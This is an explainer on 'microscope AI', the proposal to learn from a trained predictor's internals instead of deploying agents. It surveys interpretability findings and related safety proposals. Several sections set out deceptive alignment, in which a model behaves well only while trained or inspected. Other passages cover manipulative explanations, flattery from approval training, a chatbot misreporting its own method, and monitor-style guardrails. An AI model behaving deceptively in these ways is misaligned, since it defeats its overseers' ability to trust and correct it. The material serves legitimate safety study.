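# Microscope AI: learning from what a model knows instead of building AI agents

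## Trained networks, what they know, and where the idea came from

Microscope AI is a proposal for getting knowledge out of advanced artificial intelligence without building machines that act on their own. Developers would train a neural network to predict data, researchers would examine its internals to find out what it had learned, and people would decide what to do with the findings. The idea comes from AI safety, where much of the worry is about agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal. A small group of researchers who studied how neural networks work internally developed the idea between 2015 and 2019. They started from the fact that the people who build such networks mostly do not know what the networks contain.

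### How a network acquires knowledge

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, makes a convenient specimen. It takes in the pixel values of a photograph and returns a score for each of a long list of categories, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. Between input and output lie layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a set of weights, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

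a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Once training is over, the weights stay the same for every photograph, while the neurons' outputs, which researchers call activations, change with each one. The weights contain what the network has learned about dogs in general, and the activations contain its information about the particular dog in the photograph.

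A computer sets the weights automatically. The programmer writes an objective, a formula that measures how far the network's scores are from the correct labels, and starts the weights at random values. The computer then runs labelled photographs through the network, works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds the error is small. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes this procedure as a search through the space of possible weights.

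Nobody states what a dog looks like at any point in the search. Chris Olah led interpretability research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he pointed out that no human knows how to directly write a program that classifies images, yet people can train a network that does it. The finished network must hold something that amounts to knowledge of dogs, because it can tell the breeds apart. It stores that knowledge as millions of unlabelled numbers.

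### Looking inside

Interpretability is research into what a trained network has learned and how it computes its outputs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1 much as a biologist studies an organism, spending thousands of hours on individual neurons and the connections between them. They found neurons that respond to edges and curves in the early layers, and neurons that respond to wheels, floppy ears and whole dog heads in later layers. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* mentions detectors for buttons, patches of cloth and buildings in the middle of the same network. A pattern in the activations that represents something in this way is called a feature.

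How can anyone be sure that a neuron detects curves, and not something that usually comes along with curves? Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments about one family of neurons, each of which responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels at its own particular angle. Four of the arguments concern what excites the neurons:

- The photographs that excite them most contain curves at the expected angle.
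- Artificial drawings of curves excite them as well, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect.
- When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped responding and its neighbour in the family took over.
- When a computer built an image from scratch to excite one of the neurons as strongly as possible, the image came out full of curves. The value of this test, according to *Feature Visualization*, is that it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause in ordinary photographs.

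The other three arguments come from the weights. A neuron in an image network scans the picture patch by patch, so the link between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each position. In the grid linking an early, crude curve detector to a later, better one, the positive weights form a curve. Neurons in the next layers that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other things made of curves. Finally, the researchers set weights by hand to match their account of the mechanism, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. They conceded that some rare second stimulus might still excite the neurons. Even so, this is strong evidence by the standards of the field, though it concerns a very simple feature.

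One neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to wheels in the lower part of its patch of the image and windows in the upper part. The next layer has no comparable car neuron, and the car signal is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Elsewhere in the network, a single neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such mixtures make the weights hard to interpret, because one weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 different connections.

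The mixtures probably arise because a network has more features to store than neurons to store them in. The activations of a layer with n neurons can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space, and a feature as a direction in that space. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a network that uses them can store far more features than it has neurons. The features then interfere slightly with one another, but this does little harm if they seldom occur together, as with cars and dogs in photographs. Researchers call this way of storing features superposition. They have since built tools to undo it, such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list.

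The meaning of "feature" is less settled than the examples suggest. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call the notion "central yet elusive". They define features as the units of a network's representations that cannot be split into simpler independent parts, and note that these units need not match any human concept.

### Training to predict and training to act

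InceptionV1 learned to predict an image's label from its pixels. A language model similarly learns to predict the next word of a text. In both cases, the data exist before training starts, every example comes with a right answer, and the network's output doesn't affect which example comes next.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the network's output is an action that changes the situation, and a reward may arrive only many steps later. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total expected reward. Hubinger and colleagues give the toy example of an agent in a maze that receives a reward of 1 if it reaches a door and 0 if it does not. Nobody marks the correct turn at each junction. Training shapes the network by the results of its actions, strengthening whatever sequences of moves end at a door. Developers often combine the two methods. For example, they commonly train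 a chatbot first to predict text and then by reward.

Training by either method is a search, and Hubinger and colleagues asked what would follow if that search found a network that itself runs a search. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A trained network that does this is an internal optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer. The definition depends on the system's mechanism, so a bottle cap that reliably keeps water in a bottle is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Image classifiers generally don't search either. A network that predicted the results of several plans and picked the best one would be an optimizer, and its objective might differ from the one the programmers wrote. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that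 seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will earn identical rewards. They will behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red furniture. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to human evolution, which selected for the spread of genes but produced brains that plan for other ends, as when people decide not to have children. They offer this only as an analogy, and they admit that the conditions under which training produces internal optimizers are very poorly understood.

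Deceptive alignment is the most worrying version of such a mismatch. A far more capable maze agent might search for ways to collect red things and also represent the fact that it is in training. It could then predict that if it misses a door, the training algorithm will alter its weights, and the altered network will collect fewer red things later. The plan that scores best on its own objective is therefore to walk to the doors, including blue ones, for as long as training lasts. Hubinger and colleagues describe such a model as pursuing the training objective as a means to an end without having adopted it. Its training record would look just like that of an agent that really did seek doors, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of a good objective. Examining the network's insides might distinguish the two, unless the model had also learned to mislead the people examining it.

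### From telescope to microscope

The idea of using a network as an instrument to study something else goes back at least to Olah's (2015) blog post *Visualizing Representations*, which was based largely on his work as an intern with Google's deep learning group. Olah took the internal representations of several networks, which encode each word or text as a list of perhaps hundreds of numbers, and reduced them to two-dimensional maps that keep similar items close together. One of the networks had learned to predict which words occur in a given Wikipedia article. Its map showed that a large share of the encyclopedia falls into sports, music, films, species and science. Olah had not expected sports to be so big, but realized that every athlete, team, stadium and season tends to have its own article.

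Olah drew a general lesson from this finding about Wikipedia by comparing a network to a telescope. Someone who looks through a telescope can learn about the telescope from how it magnifies the sky, but what they learn about the stars is more remarkable. Similarly, he thought pictures of a network's representations teach people as much about the data as about the network, and perhaps more. People had long wanted to visualize neural networks, and he proposed using neural networks to visualize the world, which he considered almost entirely unexplored. He called the map of Wikipedia a proof of concept and was not sure it was very useful. The same post mentions microscopes when it discusses Bret Victor, a designer of computer interfaces. Victor had described microscopes and telescopes as tools that adapt the world to human senses, and he wanted tools that would do the same for thoughts beyond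 the reach of the human mind. Olah credited the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen with persuading him to take that idea seriously.

Nielsen developed it further with Shan Carter. Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, an essay in the online journal *Distill*, contrasted two pictures of what computers are for. In one picture people hand their thinking over to the machine, and AI becomes an oracle that answers questions. In the other the machine supplies new concepts and operations with which people do their own thinking. Their main example is a network trained on more than 50,000 fonts. It describes each character with 40 numbers in place of the 4,096 pixels of the full image. To find out what the network has learned about bold type, one averages the 40 numbers over some bold fonts, averages them over some ordinary fonts, and subtracts:

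bolding vector = average(bold fonts) − average(ordinary fonts)

Adding a little of this vector to any font makes it bolder. A crude program that thickens every stroke soon fills in the enclosed space at the top of a capital A. The network lowers the crossbar to keep that space open, as professional designers do to keep the letter legible, although nobody programmed that rule into it.

The font example comes close to what microscope AI would later promise, but the rule about enclosed space was only implicit in the network. Carter and Nielsen could state it because they compared the output with professional fonts and knew what to look for. They wrote that a better system would reveal such principles by itself. They also warned that networks learn errors along with insights. In some models of faces, adding a smile also makes the face look more feminine, because women smiled more often than men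 in the training photographs.

The name "microscope AI" came from Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah at OpenAI. It reached a wider audience through Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), a post about how Olah thought interpretability could help make artificial general intelligence safe. Hubinger wrote it after long exchanges with Olah and warned that it was his own interpretation of Olah's views. Olah replied that the description was "pretty accurate", but credited whatever seemed new in the post to a community of researchers around *Distill* more than to himself. He said the microscope idea in particular owed a great deal to Carter and Nielsen. He added that not everyone in that community would agree with him, especially on safety and strategy.

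Readers who know microscope AI as Olah's plan for safe AI may be surprised by how low he placed it. Hubinger's post lists four uses of interpretability in Olah's order of importance, and microscopes come last:

1. Auditing: researchers inspect a model before release and start again if it has learned something dangerous. Olah's team practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for instance so that it labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another had to find the alteration with interpretability tools alone.
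2. Deliberate design: engineers build models from an understanding of why they work, where they now proceed largely by trial and error.
3. Feedback on process: training takes account of how a model reached its answer as well as of the answer, rather as a teacher asks pupils to show their work. The danger is that the model learns only to look transparent.
4. Microscopes.

Olah was betting mainly on the other three, because he doubted that microscopes could compete with agents.

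The order also matches how much interpretability each use requires. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah described a range of outcomes. At the modest end, researchers catch some of a model's problems some of the time, which is already useful for an audit. Further along, they understand one slice of the model completely, enough to tell whether the model is manipulating someone. Further still, they understand the whole model and can be confident that nothing unsafe is going on in it. He put the microscope beyond that, at the point where people understand the model so well that they become smarter themselves. He called it "really beautiful" and harder to achieve than agents or oracles, and said he had already learned things from vision models, including how to classify dogs.

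## What counts as a microscope

People use the name "microscope AI" for several different things, and the differences bear directly on safety. The fullest definition comes from Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. It sets out a procedure with two steps:

1. Developers train a predictive model on data they want to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that the model isn't performing any optimization.
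2. They use interpretability tools to understand what the model has learned about the data, and people draw on that understanding when they make decisions.

Optimization here means an internal search for whatever scores best on some objective. If the tools reveal such a search, the developers halt. Hubinger wants to avoid internal optimizers altogether, so that developers don't have to ensure that an optimizer has the right objective. Whether a capable predictor can work without optimization is an open question, and much of the safety argument depends on the answer.

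Hubinger's earlier account was looser. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes training a predictive model, inspecting it and using the insights to inform actions, "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way". It doesn't require a check for optimization, so a system could count as a microscope under that post's definition but not under the 2020 paper's.

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who doubts that interpretability will do much for safety, proposed a rule that would allow forward passes, but only halfway through the network. A forward pass sends data through the layers once, from input to output. With InceptionV1, researchers could feed in a photograph, read the curve and wheel detectors, and stop before the network scored any dog breed. Nobody would deploy the model or see its answers.

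The halfway rule is easy to enforce, because an engineer can cut off a computation at a given layer without understanding the network. Hubinger's check is much harder, because it needs tools good enough to detect optimization. But the halfway rule doesn't limit what happens in the first half, so a network that searched through plans in its early layers would satisfy it, although Segerie adds that a microscope should not be agentic by definition.

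Taken literally, the rule would also hamper research. Researchers often test whether a feature matters by changing it and watching the final output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making partly as the ability to predict its behaviour, and checking such a prediction requires running the network through to its final output. Segerie offers his rule only as "something like" a definition, so it is probably best read as a ban on deployment.

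Sharkey and colleagues apply the term "microscope AI" to any use of interpretability to discover knowledge. Scientists train a network to model a data set, then inspect it for predictors that they may not have known about. This definition doesn't require that the network be free of optimization or that a person make the decisions. The approach appeals to scientists because neural networks can handle huge mixtures of text, images and measurements. Conventional methods of analysis can't, and they also carry their users' prior assumptions and typically look for linear relationships. The review discusses safety separately, under monitoring and auditing.

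The examples in the review fit the name only loosely. In one study, researchers trained an image network on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions to find out how facial features affect those decisions. In another, a language model turned psychology articles into a graph of causes and effects, from which researchers derived hypotheses. Because the graph is the model's output, the psychology study looks more like ordinary use of a model than an inspection of its insides.

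### Using a translator and reading it

Nearly everyone who uses the term agrees on the distinction between output and insides, though on little else. Olah liked to explain it with Google Translate. Someone who types in an English sentence gets a French sentence back and learns how to say one thing. The system must contain far more knowledge than that, since it can handle sentences that nobody has written before. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* reports that he compared Google Translate, as people ordinarily use it, to a tool or oracle. The microscope would be an interface that gave people access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system.

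Suppose a user translates a Finnish sentence about a nurse. Finnish has a single pronoun, *hän*, for "he" and "she", so the system has to pick one, and it picks "she". The user sees only the translation, but a linguist with the imagined interface could see the learned association between occupations and pronouns that produced it, and could also look up engineers and judges. The interface would show the linguist patterns in the training text as well as Finnish grammar.

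An intermediate approach is to study the model's outputs. The linguist could translate thousands of sentences and infer the pattern from the results. Carter and Nielsen worked this way when they compared their network's letters with professional fonts. Segerie points out that Go players also learn from the moves that Go programs play, without interpreting the programs' weights. People can learn a great deal like this. However, they learn only about the cases they thought to try, and only through the model's outputs, so this isn't microscope use in Olah's sense.

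### Tools and oracles

The proposal that people most often confuse with microscope AI is tool AI. It goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who at the time was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticized a research group, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that was working towards a superhuman agent with safe goals. Karnofsky wanted to know why the machine had to be an agent. Google Maps considers several routes, scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. He thought a general AI could work in the same way and would be far safer than an agent. He reduced the difference to two short programs:

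- A tool calculates which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data. It then explains the calculation to the user, including the likely effects of the action and the alternatives to it.
- An agent makes the same calculation, then carries out the action.

Tool AI differs from Hubinger's microscope because it still does the calculation that it shares with an agent. To find the action that maximizes a parameter, a program has to search through possible actions, which makes it an optimizer under the definition that Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019. Karnofsky saw little danger in this, because the program only displays the results of its search and has no overarching aim that it could further by tricking anyone. His argument assumes that programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, as he believed they could in nearly all modern software. That assumption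 is reasonable for software that people write line by line, but nobody writes the steps in a trained network, and finding out whether it has such steps requires interpretability.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that explaining a plan could involve a hidden second search. A program that explains its plans must choose among possible explanations. If it chooses by predicting how each would affect the user's beliefs, it is searching for ways to affect a human mind. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader of the debate, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and near, and this answer alone leads the patient to commit suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

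He also doubted that people could check the answers. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more advanced system might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could work out whether the protein would fold as predicted. A laboratory could make the protein to test it, but people can't test a plan this way if they get only one try at it in the real world.

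With microscope AI, people examine a model's internals instead of relying on its explanations. Training shapes a predictor's activations to reduce prediction error and doesn't reward them for their effect on a reader, unless developers also train the model to look good under inspection. But people may still be unable to check what they find, because a pattern inside the network can predict well and be too complicated for anyone to follow.

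Karnofsky insisted that his tool was not an oracle. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was either a dangerous agent kept confined or an agent carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. His tool would not want anything. Yudkowsky still called it a "planning Oracle". In the plainer sense, an oracle is any system that people use by asking it questions and reading its answers, whatever goes on inside, and today's chatbots fit that description. The plainer sense is enough for the contrast with microscopes, because people use both tools and oracles for their outputs.

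### Audits, services and scientists

An audit uses the same tools as a microscope for a different purpose. One proposal in Hubinger's overview is to train an agent by reinforcement learning, inspect it for deception or other dangerous behaviour, and release it if it passes. Developers never deploy a microscope, by contrast. Hubinger's definition of a microscope does include an audit, since it involves checking the model for optimization.

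Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes comprehensive AI services, in which general ability comes from a large collection of systems instead of a single general agent. Each system performs a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a circuit or training another system. Some may act, but none pursues broad goals over long periods. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* mentions Drexler as a notable exception to the common view that agents are the shortest path to general AI. Drexler's safeguard is the way people divide up the work, so it doesn't depend on anyone understanding how a service works internally.

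STEM AI, another proposal in Hubinger's overview, restricts what the model knows. Developers would train it purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to make sure that its computations concerned nothing else. The aim is to avoid modelling humans, rather than to avoid building agents as with Hubinger's microscope, on the theory that a system with no detailed model of people is much less able to trick them. STEM AI is a kind of tool, because people would use its solutions. It can overlap with microscope AI, and Hubinger suggests that its developers might also try to prevent all internal optimization. But a system that can't model humans can't help researchers align other AI systems with human wishes, and its inventions might make dangerous AI easier to build. A microscope's training data isn't restricted in this way and could include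 everything people have written.

Scientist AI is the closest of these proposals to a microscope in spirit. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has described the aim as "pure knowledge machines" with no self and no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observed data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Each answer is a probability that some statement is true, given the question and its context. Users can ask for a justification of each step in the explanation.

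The designers mainly want to keep Scientist AI from having hidden goals. A forecast can change what it forecasts, as when a prediction about an election sways voters, and a system that gained from such effects might come to exploit them. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which Scientist AI does not exist or has no influence. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026), LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, says that training rewards it for how well its hypotheses explain the data and never for what happens as a result of its answers. Training also separates "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true". A system that imitates human text may pick up human aims along with facts, so Scientist AI would instead treat the text as evidence about the people who wrote it.

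LawZero announced this design along with a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. The argument applies only if those conditions hold, and this summary of it comes from LawZero itself.

By the plain definition, Scientist AI is an oracle, because people rely on its answers, and its justifications are answers too. Bengio and colleagues offer it as an alternative to agents, but they also want it to serve as a guardrail for them. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the combined system would block the action if the risk was too high. Scientist AI could therefore make agents easier to deploy.

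The project is still under development in 2026, but it is now well funded. LawZero began in June 2025 with $30 million, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, or $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026 it announced C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will go towards more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. When he launched LawZero, Bengio said he hoped to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading models. He thought a guardrail had to be at least as smart as the agent it monitored.

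| Proposal | What people use | Who or what acts | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope AI (2020 definition) | Knowledge read from inside the model | People | No optimization in the model |
| Tool AI | Plans and scores on display | People | The program explains and does not execute |
| Oracle | Answers | People | Containment, or carefully designed aims |
| Audited agent | Actions | The agent | Inspection before release |
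| Comprehensive AI services | Results of many bounded tasks | People and limited services | No single general agent |
| STEM AI | Solutions to technical problems | People | No model of humans |
| Scientist AI | Probabilities and explanations | People, or agents under its guard | No reward for the effects of its answers |

### Four borderline cases

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, and researchers have since examined its network for chess concepts. Sharkey and colleagues count this work as microscope AI. It does not meet Hubinger's definition, because AlphaZero was trained to win games that its own moves shaped, and it chooses moves by searching ahead for the best one. Segerie's essay supports both views. He treats a study of AlphaZero as a test of microscope AI (an unsuccessful one, in his opinion), but he also argues that a system that must experiment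 to find something out is no longer a microscope.

This matters little in chess, where AlphaZero's moves can't hurt anyone. It would matter much more for an agent that learned by running a business or operating computers on the internet, because it would be acting throughout training and could do harm before anyone inspected it. After training, its developers would have a working agent that they might be tempted to release under competitive pressure. The work on AlphaZero can show that people are able to learn from a network's internals, but not that they could have gained the same knowledge without first building the agent.

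Asking a chatbot what it knows about protein folding is not microscope use under any of the definitions, although the psychology study in Sharkey and colleagues' review comes close to being an exception. The user reads the output without inspecting the model. This matters because the usual way of training chatbots, by imitation and then by users' approval, may lead to flattery in mild cases and deception in serious ones, as LawZero warns. Even an honest chatbot may depend on patterns it can't put into words, just as Google Translate can apply grammar rules it has no means of stating.

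A second AI that reads the first one's activations and describes them in English is one kind of reporter, a method or trained system that turns a model's internal state into statements people can use. It counts as a microscope under the loose definition, and Sharkey and colleagues expect automation to bring microscope AI to scientists who lack the expertise for it now. Hubinger doesn't specify in his definition whether an interpretability tool may itself be an AI, but the 2019 post describes a future in which human inspectors have AI assistance, so he would presumably allow it. This setup only partly satisfies Segerie's halfway rule, because the first model can stop in the middle but the second has to run to the end to write its description.

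With that split, people rely on the second model's answers instead of the first's, so the problems with oracles now apply to the second model. The split is still an improvement if people can test the second model's descriptions. For example, if it says that a feature stands for the boundary of a gene, researchers can feed new stretches of DNA to the first model and see whether the feature responds at gene boundaries. If people can't check the descriptions, the second model needs as much scrutiny as the first, including Hubinger's check for optimization.

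In the last case, a machine acts directly on the insights from a microscope. For example, software might read the internal features of a model that predicts chemical reactions and use them to steer an automated laboratory. The 2019 post explicitly allows this. Segerie's rule and the loose definition also allow it, since neither restricts how the insights are used. Only the 2020 definition excludes it, because it requires the understanding to guide human decisions.

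In Karnofsky's example of two programs, the laboratory software takes in knowledge, works out what to do and does it, so the predictor and the software together form an agent, even if nothing in the predictor alone is agentic. But automation comes in degrees. A chemist who reads a rule out of the network, understands it, tests it and writes it into the laboratory's control program has done ordinary engineering, and a person has judged the rule before any machine applies it. When new readings reach the machine continuously, nobody can catch an error in one before the machine acts on it.

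## Why a microscope might be safer than an agent

The safety argument for microscopes is scattered across Hubinger's overview and the online discussion that followed *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Put together, it has four premises:

1. The worst risks come from AI systems that choose their outputs for the sake of the consequences.
2. A predictive model can contain a good model of the world without choosing outputs in this way.
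3. Interpretability tools can confirm that no internal optimizer, a process that searches for whatever best meets some objective, has formed inside the model.
4. If knowledge passes through people before anyone acts on it, people keep control of the decisions.

### Outputs and their consequences

In that discussion, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought the important safety feature of a microscope was that the system doesn't model the consequences of its outputs. A system that doesn't predict how readers will react can't choose a statement because it will mislead them, so it can't deliberately manipulate or deceive them. Agents can't have this feature, since a robot can't vacuum a floor without predicting where its motor settings will take it. Oracles may have it, depending on how people build them. Olah likewise thought that systems trained by reinforcement learning raise a much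 wider range of accident concerns than systems trained to predict.

Many systems do harm without choosing their outputs for their effects. A translator that calls every nurse "she" when translating from Finnish, which has no gendered pronouns, misleads its users without predicting anything about them. But that kind of error doesn't change while people look for it and work to correct it. A system that chooses outputs for their effects may choose different ones when it predicts an inspection, like the maze agent that walks to blue doors only during training. This is a good reason to consider such systems more dangerous, though it doesn't account for people who misuse a harmless predictor.

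A model trained on human writing will contain a lot of information about how people react to what they read. Byrnes's safety feature doesn't require the model to lack this information. Byrnes saw no reason in principle why the model would have to apply it to its own outputs.

### Modelling and optimizing

A commenter called Gurkenglas argued that someone has to give an oracle an incentive to answer questions usefully, while "microscopes cannot help but understand". People show a microscope a situation and then read the internal model it builds. Olah said this contrast matched his own reasons.

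*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the size of the sum, while another works out that the last digit must be 5. When the researchers asked the chatbot how it had reached 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as taught in school. The researchers think it learned to explain sums from explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add. Reading the features gave them a better account of the chatbot's method than asking it did.

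Another commenter, Ofer, replied that developers have to train a microscope too, and that it also has an incentive to give useful answers, in this case about which word comes next. Ofer argued that microscopes differ from oracles only in how people use them after training, so developers should use only safe training procedures. Ofer was right that a microscope is no safer than its training. But training a network to predict text doesn't reward it for its effect on a reader, and it also gives the network no incentive to store its knowledge in a form that people can read.

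Hubinger raised a harder problem, which is that modelling and optimizing may not come apart. Suppose a world model can say which action is best for some agent in some situation. To answer, it has to find

best action = the action a that maximizes the expected value of U, given situation x and action a

where U measures how much the agent likes each outcome. Finding a maximum means comparing the options, so a model that answers such questions correctly is probably running some kind of optimization inside. Hubinger saw three ways out. Developers could rule out such questions, make sure that the model estimates the answers without optimizing, or find some other way to make the questions safe.

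It would be difficult to rule out internal search in a model trained on records of human life, because those records are full of people trying to choose well. To predict the next move in a game between two strong chess players, a model has to work out what a strong player would do. It might do this with rules of thumb, such as a preference for moves that attack two pieces at once, without comparing possible moves. We need experiments to find out whether training produces rules of thumb or a search.

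An argument from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, concerns predictors that are as good as a predictor can be. The universal prior is a mathematical ideal of prediction. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)

The forecast is a weighted vote among the programs. Christiano argued that this ideal predictor is malign. Some short programs simulate a simple universe for so long that intelligent beings evolve there. Those beings might work out that someone elsewhere bases important decisions on the universal prior. They could then make their universe output correct predictions for a long time, and a false one when it served them best. If such programs are short enough to hold a large share of the vote, the ideal predictor contains deceptive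 optimizers.

Hubinger took this argument seriously enough to conclude that microscope AI probably fails if one judges its training objective by the models with the lowest possible error. But he pointed out that the argument relies on the universal prior, a limit that no computer can calculate. Approximations that run in a reasonable amount of time could be completely fine, and he considered it a very open question whether deceptive optimization would arise in practice. His reply seems strong for any network that people could train, since none has room to simulate a universe. It is less reassuring about ordinary deceptive alignment, in which a model predicts well as a means to some other end, because that doesn't require a simulated civilization.

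### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. It combines a network that suggests moves with a separate program that searches through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search program and asked whether the network looks ahead by itself. Leela's network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it chooses a move after a single pass through them.

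This network counts as a predictor here because its developers trained it on existing records from an earlier version of the engine, with a right answer for every position. Those answers came from a search, so Leela is a good test of what happens when a network learns to predict an optimizer.

The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve those. They also discarded the ones Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 and delivers checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should contain information about h4 while it is still choosing the knight move.

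Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test one square at a time. They ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied one square's activations into the run on the original position, and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell. In layer 10, replacing the activations for the square of the player's next move after the winning one (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The researchers excluded the square of the winning move and the altered squares, which were bound to matter. Among the remaining squares, the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take 50% down to about 37%.

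They also found one component in layer 12 that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. Setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a network's activations, to identify the square of the player's next move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

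There is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in positions of this kind. Jenner and colleagues avoided calling this search, because they had followed only one line of play and hadn't tested whether the network compares several. They had also picked positions where look-ahead was especially likely. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's turn as a move, and that it considers several sequences. How much it does so varies greatly with the position. This comes close to the search that Hubinger worried about, and it arose in a network trained only to match existing answers.

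### Planned words in language models

Chess may favour look-ahead more than most subjects do, so language models are a useful comparison. They produce one word at a time, but Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to consider possible rhymes before it starts a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The "rabbit" features also influenced the word "like", which sets up the comparison, and suppressing them changed the middle of the line to suit "habit".

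The researchers then switched on the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. The next line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. They had found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either their tools missed some, or the model doesn't always plan.

Claude is a weak test case for microscopes, because chatbots are rarely pure predictors. It is also a closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce the result. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. These included base models, which have had no chatbot training.

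Their method resembles the one that produced the bolding vector for fonts. They averaged a model's activations at the end of many first lines that called for one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference between the two averages at a single point while the model was writing. In one case, this changed the end of the second line from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light", altering the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

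They also had each model fill in the missing last word of second lines it had written, with the first line hidden. All 23 models supplied the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words in the line must have been leading towards it. Plain predictors, including quite small ones, therefore do a simple kind of planning.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for planning. A model counts as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that suit it. Reading a future word from the activations isn't enough, since one could do that with a model that merely counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", a model must already represent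 "accountant" in some form.

The largest of the five models, with 14 billion weights, chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always chose "a". When the researchers switched off the features for the planned noun, the models did worse on the "an" sentences. When they multiplied those features by five in sentences that a model had got wrong, the model did much better. In rhyming couplets, however, even the larger models seldom shaped the line to reach a rhyme, though they often identified one in advance.

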